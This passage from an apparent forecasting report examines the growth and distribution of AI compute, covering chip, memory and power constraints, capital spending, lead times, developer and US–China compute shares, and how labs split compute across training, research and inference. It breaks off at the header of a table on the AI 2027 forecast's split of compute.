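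All of these counts are estimates, because chip makers don't publish full sales figures. Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for individual chips typically run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it, and revisions can be large. In March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after new disclosures from Amazon. A revision of that size to the whole stock is unlikely, because Nvidia's chips make up most of the total and the estimates for them are the most reliable.

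The largest single installations offer a partial check, since outsiders can see them being built. The performance of the leading supercomputers studied by Pilz and colleagues grew by a factor of 2.5 a year up to 2025. Their cost doubled every 13 months, according to Epoch AI, which is a factor of 1.9 a year. The remaining factor of 1.3 a year came from cheaper computation, in line with the long-run trend in chip prices.

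The compute of the largest AI data centre has grown faster since August 2024, doubling every seven months (3.3 times a year), according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, the largest was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100 equivalents. By mid-2026 it was a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with roughly 700,000. Each site had about 2 per cent of all the compute sold up to that point, so the largest sites have grown at about the same pace as the world's stock.

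### Chip and memory supply

Chip supply became the tightest limit on the building boom in 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). In the previous two years, the usual limit had been power for data centres. Rental prices reflect this change. An H100 normally gets cheaper to rent as better chips arrive, but by spring 2026 it cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) put the recent rise in the cost of Nvidia compute time at 48 per cent.

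As Dean predicted, advanced packaging and HBM ran short before logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. Two doublings from Dean's 3 per cent in 2023 also give 12 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging capacity, and memory became the main bottleneck. Memory will probably remain tight through 2027.

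Dean expected wafer supply to become a limit after 2027, but it did so around two years earlier. TSMC's 3-nanometre line ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100 per cent by the end of the year, and the company delayed maintenance to keep machines running. TSMC's chief executive now says wafers are the bottleneck.

The calculation went wrong because it treated other customers' capacity as available to AI companies. AI companies can outbid phone makers for some of it, but TSMC reserves production for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when they pay less, in case demand for AI collapses. Dean also counted the 5- and 3-nanometre lines together, although the newest AI chips are concentrated on the 3-nanometre line.

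Memory is even scarcer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and each generation of AI chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, up from 141 on the H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024. CNAS reports that some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026) cites a forecast that memory will account for more than half of all semiconductor revenue in 2026.

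Memory makers and TSMC could have built more capacity, but both invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as demand for AI chips surged. They were cautious because customers had placed the same order with several suppliers during the pandemic, which left manufacturers with excess capacity. Memory makers had even more reason for caution, since repeated gluts have reduced their industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the memory makers are all investing heavily now, but a new fab takes two to four years to build, so the supply of chips in 2026 largely reflects how cautiously these few companies invested in 2023.

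Supply can grow quickly even during a shortage. The compute sold each quarter kept growing at about 2.5 times a year while rental prices climbed. The shortage mainly rules out faster growth, since extra money will mostly bid up prices until new fabs open. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

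### Electric power

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* predicted that power would limit the growth of training runs first, followed by chip manufacturing, and the two limits arrived in that order. Data-centre operators still list grid connections among their problems, but CNAS notes that OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their main constraint had moved from power to chips. Only months earlier, Microsoft had named energy as its chief concern.

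AI's demand for electricity is larger than Dean forecast. Dean expected the world's AI chips to need 15 GW in 2025, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e, but OpenAI used 1.9 GW to run about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 1,100 watts each. New Carlisle's 1.1 GW works out at nearly 1,600 watts per H100e. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double the power the chips alone would draw.

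If each year the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 and energy efficiency improves by about 35 per cent, power has to grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.35, or about 1.85, a year. It would then rise from 30 GW to about 100 GW by the end of 2027, well above the 62 GW in Dean's table.

The founder of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks power is a solvable problem because data centres can generate their own with fuel cells or converted aircraft engines (Wallstreetcn, 2026). This is more expensive than grid power, but chips cost so much that leaving them idle is worse. Supplying enough power to a single site is harder. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 GW, and the bottom of that range is almost four times New Carlisle's capacity.

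Power and chips can also limit each other. A company that expects to be short of electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to build fabs. If more power then becomes available than the company expected, there will be too few chips to use it.

### Capital spending

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. Dean had forecast $600 billion for AI data centres worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The companies' totals are only loosely comparable with Dean's forecast, because they include some spending that isn't for AI and leave out every other buyer. Some of the increase also pays for higher memory prices,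 which adds no compute.

However, all the companies except Microsoft now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, so further growth depends on lenders and investors, who have so far been willing to fund it. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first instalment was $35 billion for one gigawatt.

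The size of the economy would limit growth of this kind within a few years. If price-performance improves 1.49 times a year, spending must grow 2.5 / 1.49, or 1.68, times a year for sales of compute to keep growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, spending grows about eightfold in four years. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending in 2026 at almost 1 per cent of the world's output, so by 2030 it would be approaching 8 per cent of today's output. Epoch AI argues that spending near that scale is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth first.

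The world's stock of AI compute would keep growing even if spending on chips stopped growing, because chips bought earlier keep working. Suppose the world has 31 million H100e and added 19 million of them in the past year, as it did in the year to mid-2026. If annual spending then stayed flat and chips stopped improving, the stock would still grow by 61 per cent in the first year, 38 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the third. If price-performance instead kept improving at its long-run rate of 1.32 times a year, the same spending would increase the stock by 81, 59 and 49 per cent. Growth would then settle towards 32 per cent a year rather than zero.

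This leaves out chips that wear out or get switched off. Epoch AI ignores retirements too, which is reasonable for now because chips last several years and most of the stock is less than two years old. Retirements would matter much more if spending stayed flat for a long time. If chips also stopped improving, the stock would stop growing once retirements matched purchases.

### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer to build, by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in cost, and Epoch AI used this to argue in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At around $300 billion, a developer would need new fabs, which take four to five years.

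The argument also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that investors are cautious, expanding in stages and waiting to see whether each stage pays off before funding the next. Longer lead times lengthen each wait and so slow the growth of compute. If investors committed all their money at once, long lead times would delay the compute but not slow its growth.

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. Without delays, each further 2.2-fold increase would take a year. A factor of 2.2 is about a third of the way to tenfold on a logarithmic scale, so under Epoch AI's rule each stage takes about 0.34 years longer than the one before (1 year, then 1.34, then 1.68 and so on). This simplified calculation gives the following dates.

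| OpenAI's compute | At a steady 2.2 times a year | With growing lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

Epoch AI's own dates for the trillion-dollar cluster are around 2030 and around 2035. The result depends heavily on how much time a tenfold increase is assumed to add. Epoch AI considers it plausible that it adds only four months, in which case the same calculation gives 2032.

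Spending growth has so far sped up, although the forecast was for it to be slowing by now. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The five large companies' capital spending had been growing by about 70 per cent a year, and by the third quarter it was more than double its level a year earlier. The delays in the table are small at this stage, so one year of data cannot refute the forecast.

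The assumption that investors wait looks weak. Revenue has come sooner than the argument assumed, with Anthropic's annualised revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Buyers are also committing years ahead. CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, along with all the output of an Arizona fab on which construction had not begun. When projects overlap like this, long lead times slow growth much less. Building times still limit supply, though, and they led to the chip shortage when demand exceeded what had been planned for.

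### Forecasts to 2031

Chip makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach about 135 million H100e by the end of 2027, 340 million by the end of 2028 and more than 5 billion by the end of 2031.

In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (August 2026), Satariano, Mozur and colleagues gave a lower figure of 200 million chips by the end of 2028, ten times the current level. They started from 20 million chips and doubled the total every nine months. But the 20 million figure is from the end of 2025, and the nine-month doubling time applies to sales measured in H100 equivalents, so their forecast is lower than the trend implies.

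Forecasts that model the supply chain show growth slowing. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, projected in 2025 that the world would have 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. It has since cut that to 300 GW, according to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast. The final version extends the revised curve to about 370 GW in 2031, with annual growth in gigawatts falling from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times.

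Lithography is the main reason for the slowdown. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and it makes fewer than 100 a year. The Europe 2031 forecast assumes about 700 machines in use by 2031, enough in theory to produce chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. Chips for phones and computers also need EUV machines, and if AI got half the capacity, the limit would be 390 to 430 GW, not far above the forecast total.

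New Carlisle cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, another 340 GW would cost about $11 trillion, or $1.8 trillion a year for six years. That is roughly double what the five largest spenders are now investing, but less implausible than the cost of continuing the trend.

Compute grows faster than the power used to run it because chips keep getting more efficient. If efficiency improves by 30 to 40 per cent a year, 370 GW at the end of 2031 would run between 1 and 2 billion H100e. That is at least 50 times the stock at the end of 2025, but less than half of what the current sales trend would give.

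## How compute is divided among companies and countries

A developer's compute depends on the size of the world's stock and on the developer's share of it. The leading developers' shares have been rising, so a simulation has to assume how fast a share can grow and at what level it will stop growing. Most of the data come from Epoch AI, which estimates separately who owns AI chips and who uses them.

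### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. SpaceX, smaller cloud companies and many other buyers owned the rest.

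Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design as belonging to those two companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to trace because Nvidia rarely names its customers, but it has said that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and then checks the result against each company's capital spending.

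Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. The check showed that if this share had stayed constant, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, just as Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent. Adjustments like this make the split among the five companies less certain than their combined total, which Nvidia's own statements help to establish.

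### Who uses them

Ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a frontier developer has. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta use many of their chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2024.

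| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent range for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× |
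| Sum of the five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | | 4.2× |

The five best-known frontier developers together had 38 per cent of the world's operating compute if 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or 51 per cent if 12 million were. At least half of the world's AI compute therefore probably went elsewhere, for example to smaller AI companies, image and video generation, and recommendation systems.

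Epoch AI based each estimate on what the company had disclosed, so some are much more certain than others. SpaceXAI's is the closest to a count, because SpaceX has published the number of chips in its two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was running by the end of the year. Epoch AI's documentation gives an estimate of 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the table's.

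Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into chips by assuming that each year OpenAI added the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e, only 6 per cent below the estimate from power.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the cloud bill implies about 506,000 H100e and the power figure about 384,000. OpenAI's estimated growth in 2025 is therefore about 4.5-fold by power but 3.2-fold by spending. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they require fewer assumptions.

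The estimate for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI is not a neutral source on its rival, and the figure seems high given Anthropic's cloud spending. It gives Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured by power, but Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and many of its chips are cheaper ones from Amazon and Google, which could explain the gap. One Amazon campus in Indiana already held about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, so a total of more than a million is plausible.

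The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta involve the most guesswork. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Its finance chief has said around half of its AI compute serves cloud customers, some of whom use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work and models took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half. That averages 46 per cent of the total, or about 1.6 million H100e.

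Meta was running the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of this compute went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, but the share could be as low as a third or as high as four-fifths. These estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta's lab more than Anthropic.

Disclosures for 2026 are incomplete. SpaceX reported a capacity of 1 gigawatt at the end of March. Anthropic's IPO prospectus names the kinds of chips it uses but not their proportions or its capacity in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic's spending suggests that it has been catching up with OpenAI. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of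 2025. OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter. But Anthropic has been buying capacity at short notice and high prices, so its compute has probably grown less than its spending.

### Colossus 1

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its AI division. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s. Based on the table's figures for the end of 2025, moving that much compute would reduce SpaceXAI's total by 46 per cent and increase Anthropic's by 24 per cent. The deal required no new construction and did not change the share of the world's chips that SpaceX owns.

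SpaceXAI could give up this compute because SpaceX was expanding so quickly. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis, and Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of that remained for SpaceXAI. SpaceX has since found other customers. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month, even though it rents its own chips to Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh calculates in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that Google is paying about twice the going hourly rate. Large developers pay more because they need many chips in one secure place.

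A developer can lose rented compute as quickly as it gained it. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were initially $1.25 billion a month. By October they were due to be about $3.1 billion a month into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anyone forecasting the two companies' compute for the end of 2027 has to guess whether the contract will still be in force.

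AI companies may also come to own more of the chips they use. Anthropic has begun obtaining chips directly from suppliers and installing them in rented data centres. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts Anthropic's total spending commitments at about $895 billion, including $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom. It isn't obvious who would count as the owner of leased chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* aims to show who controls the compute and doesn't apply a strict legal test of ownership.

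### The shares in AI 2027

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* covers the ownership and use of compute through the end of 2027. It follows one leading company, which Dean assumes for illustration to be OpenAI. In the forecast, the company's share of the world's compute rises from about 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 15–20 per cent at the end of 2027. The world's stock grows by a factor of 2.25 a year and the company's share by 1.5, so the company's compute grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year, or nearly fortyfold over the three years.

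Dean has the leader's share of compute growing by a factor of 1.5 a year in a chart, but 1.4 in the section on training runs. Starting from 5 per cent, the share would reach 17 per cent after three years at the higher rate and just under 14 per cent at the lower one, which is below Dean's range. At the lower rate, the leader's compute would grow by a factor of 3.15 a year, or about 31 over the three years. The lower rate reduces the leader's estimated compute at the end of 2027 by about a fifth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

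Dean expects the other frontier developers to gain share too. By the end of 2027, he forecasts that Anthropic will use 11 per cent of the world's compute, xAI 12 per cent, Google's frontier work 16 per cent and Meta's 6 per cent. With OpenAI at 20 per cent, the five would have 65 per cent, up from 21 per cent in 2024. Much of the increase would come from Google and Meta moving their existing chips to frontier AI, with Google raising the fraction it uses this way from 30 to 90 per cent. Most of the rest would come from smaller users, who lose share because their compute grows more slowly than the world's total.

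OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were 8.7 per cent of the 20 million sold, close to the 9 per cent that Dean forecast for the leading company in the months around the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated a higher share for OpenAI at that date, 10 to 15 per cent, but this is a share of the world's operating compute, whereas Dean's percentages are shares of all the chips produced, including those not yet installed.

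The forecast for the five developers as a group has also held up. Measured against chips sold, their combined share rose from a little over a fifth at the end of 2024 to 31 per cent a year later. If it grew at the same percentage rate for two more years, it would reach 60 to 65 per cent. One year of growth is weak evidence for this extrapolation, especially since the earlier figures are less certain.

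Dean's forecast was less accurate for individual companies. Its starting value for Anthropic, 360,000 H100e in 2024, is about 1.7 times Epoch AI's current estimate. Dean also assumed that xAI would keep all its chips for itself, which stopped being true when Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share after *t* years is 20 per cent × (4/3)^*t*. It reaches 100 per cent after 5.6 years, or in mid-2031 if the example starts at the end of 2025. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

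Epoch AI uses the term "headroom" for the unused part of the world's compute. How long headroom lasts depends on the ratio between two growth rates, so a modest change in either rate can lengthen or shorten it considerably. Every row of the table starts from 20 per cent.

| Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Years to 40 per cent | Years to 80 per cent | Years to 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
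| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 4× | 3.3× | 3.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 | 11.2 |

Each of these rates has some support. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's compute had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, but the latest annual figure, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is only 2.6. The fourfold rate for developers matches OpenAI's recent growth, while Dwarkesh assumes that a leading lab's compute triples every year. If the developers' compute keeps quadrupling every year and the world's keeps growing at its latest rate, the headroom runs out in late 2029.

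The starting share is the premise least likely to be wrong. Epoch AI's newer estimates give OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 2.9 million H100e, or 18 to 24 per cent of the operating stock. But the calculation may need to include more than two developers. If all five in the earlier table started with 38 per cent of the stock and quadrupled their compute every year while the stock tripled, they would hold all of it in a little over three years.

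Fourfold annual growth is less certain. OpenAI has forecast internally that its data-centre capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will grow by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2025, compared with about 3 before. With chips becoming about 35 per cent more efficient each year, its compute would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Growth also depends on revenue and investors. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, much less than in the second, though at that rate it would still more than quadruple in a year.

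The argument also assumes that other users will give up chips they already have, which they would have to do once the two developers hold more than two-thirds of the world's compute. If the developers start a year with exactly two-thirds and quadruple their compute, they end it with eight-thirds of the world's opening stock. The world's stock only triples in that time, so everyone else is left with one-third of the opening stock, the same amount as before. On Epoch AI's original premises, the developers reach a two-thirds share after about 4.2 years, well before the theoretical limit.

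Other users may not want to give up their chips. Customers have reserved much of the world's cloud capacity under long contracts, and recommendation systems bring Google and Meta substantial advertising revenue. A developer with enough money can persuade some of these users, as Anthropic persuaded SpaceX, but the price is likely to rise as fewer chips remain. American developers are also unlikely to get much of the compute in China. A realistic ceiling on the two developers' share is therefore well below 100 per cent.

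The assumption most likely to fail is that the world's stock of compute grows independently of what the leading developers do. Chip makers expand because customers order more chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for a growing share of those orders. The larger the developers' share of the stock, the more their growth adds to it. If two developers hold 20 per cent between them, quadrupling their compute adds 60 per cent to the world's stock, but if they hold 50 per cent, it adds 150 per cent. If factories can meet those orders, the world's stock grows faster and the headroom lasts longer. Because chips and memory are in short supply, the orders may push up prices instead.

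Quadrupling the world's stock of compute every year would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, at the recent rate of improvement in price-performance. From Epoch AI's rough starting point of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would rise to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is between a sixth and a fifth of what the world now produces in a year.

A simulation that runs past 2030 should therefore slow the growth of the leaders' compute towards the growth rate of the world's total stock, unless it also assumes that AI greatly enlarges the economy. The timing of this slowdown is uncertain by several years. The leaders' growth could fall from 4 times a year to 2.6 times or less if the world's growth rate doesn't rise.

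### The United States and China

Estimates of the American advantage over China in compute vary by a factor of three. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, puts it at about 9 to 1. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives roughly 16 to 1. Dean's shares for 2024 and 2027 imply 5 or 6 to 1. The estimates differ mostly because they count different chips as Chinese.

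According to Epoch AI's ownership data, the five largest American owners have 71 per cent of the world's compute and Chinese companies have just over 5 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to 1. If other American companies own half of what remains, the ratio of American to Chinese compute is about 16 to 1. For China, Epoch AI counts everything Huawei makes, the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export controls, and earlier legal imports. It assumes that Huawei's chips run at their rated speed, which they may not reach in practice.

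The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, which is modest compared with the roughly 1 million H100e in the official count. Foreign rentals may matter more. Dean guessed that China used about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. This assumption raised the estimate of China's share in 2024 from 9 to 14 per cent.

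A ratio of 9 to 1 is therefore a reasonable middle estimate. If the United States has 75 per cent of the world's compute, then at that ratio China has a little over 8 per cent, or about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Smuggling and foreign rentals would have to supply about 600,000 to 700,000 of them. Chips can also be counted by location. Understanding AI reports that more than 70 per cent of AI compute is in the United States and that the share is growing.

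A national advantage in compute does not produce a proportionate lead in AI. A developer whose compute quadruples every year takes 19 months to grow ninefold and two years to grow sixteenfold. Yet according to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

Part of the explanation is that no American developer has the whole country's compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which corresponds to 11 months of growth. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by training on the output of American models. The ratio between individual developers is more useful for simulating who builds the most capable model, while the national ratio is a better guide to how many AI systems each country could run.

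### How simulations represent rivals

Many simulations follow a single developer. Dean's forecast calculates training runs, costs and internal uses only for the leading company, and the company's rivals mainly determine how much compute is left for it. This is adequate for estimating when the first developer will reach a given level of ability, provided that the leader's share of compute follows the assumed path. Such a model cannot show how close the second developer is, or what the leader does when a rival catches up.

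A modeller can give each of several developers a share of the compute. If those shares are fixed, every developer's compute grows at the same rate and their order never changes. Recent data fit that assumption badly. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in 2025 and Anthropic overtook Meta. Letting the shares change over time, as Dean does, is more realistic, but the modeller still has to decide in advance who gains.

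Comparisons between countries also depend on whether each country's developers act together. Dean expects China to concentrate about 90 per cent of its compute in one national effort by the end of 2027. That effort would have 12 per cent of the world's compute, against 20 per cent for the leading American company. The American company would have only 1.7 times as much compute as the Chinese effort, even though the United States as a whole would have about six times as much as China. Parrack thinks relying on the national ratio is open to a serious objection, because China might pool its compute when the United States can't.

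Treating American developers as one can distort the results in the other direction. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI. With 9 units of compute for the United States and 1 for China, the ratio is (9 − 0.5) / 0.5, which subtracts the American research compute only once. If five competing American developers each matched the Chinese effort, the United States would have 6.5 units left and the ratio would be 13.

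In tabletop exercises, the participants decide how compute is divided. They play company leaders and government officials in an imagined crisis or over a few years of AI progress, and the organisers decide what follows from their choices. Players can rent compute to one another, trade it or pool it in a national project. A deal like the one for Colossus 1 could easily come up in such a game, whereas a model with fixed shares excludes it. But the outcome depends heavily on who is playing, and organisers can't repeat an exercise thousands of times to see how often each outcome occurs.

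## How one company divides its compute between research, training and customers

Two developers with the same number of chips can progress at very different rates, depending on what the chips do. Some do the final training runs for models the company releases. Others run experiments to test ideas for better models, or generate synthetic data, which is text that existing models write to train new ones. A growing number run AI systems that do research inside the company. The rest run models for customers or monitor models for misuse and unsafe behaviour.

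A simulation needs this split because each use of compute affects AI progress differently. Training compute helps determine how capable the next model is, while research compute affects how quickly software efficiency improves. Compute that serves customers brings in revenue to buy more chips.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The most detailed breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*. It starts from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread its research costs over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only part of what it spent. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. That brings the total to $6.8 billion, about 74 per cent of it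 for research and development (R&D), which includes both training and research.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Its run probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values (63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give a cost of about $390 million. GPT-4o took at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost less than $100 million at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, which was 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute and 7 per cent of its total compute spending.

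The conclusion holds even if the inputs are quite inaccurate. With all three GPT-4.5 inputs at the top of their ranges, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of R&D spending. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share spent on final runs falls to 8 per cent.

The inference share is less certain, because Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models in its own products and OpenAI's accounts presumably leave that compute out. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's inference may have cost less than OpenAI's own. If it cost the same, inference would rise from 26 to 42 per cent of the total and R&D would fall to 58 per cent. But OpenAI may have had no way to move the chips Microsoft used to research, so a simulation of OpenAI's choices can reasonably exclude them.

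In Epoch AI's title, "experiments" covers the 90 per cent of R&D spending that did not go to final training runs. That money paid for tests of new ideas, synthetic data, rehearsals for the final runs and models that OpenAI never released. The final runs took 10 per cent of the spending but probably more than 10 per cent of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

### Later disclosures

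Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion, so the low share for final runs isn't limited to the largest developers.

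A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But much of the difference comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. That figure is too low, because the R&D total still includes work on Hailuo.

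OpenAI's final training runs may have become an even smaller share of its R&D compute in 2025. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion.

Anthropic's IPO filing has more recent figures, but they are accounting costs and don't separate training from experiments. Tom's Hardware estimated from them that training, research and internal use made up at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. It put the share for paying customers at most at 27 per cent, down from 44 per cent, and the share for free users at most at 7 per cent.

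Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, while the cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled. Revenue per dollar spent on serving rose from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 a year later. A simulation that ties revenue to the compute used to serve customers would have missed most of that growth.

Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers publish how they allocate compute. Its own first figure covers one week in July 2026, when safety work used 6 per cent of the company's AI R&D compute, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

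### The split in AI 2027

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* divides the leading company's compute as follows, in per cent.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
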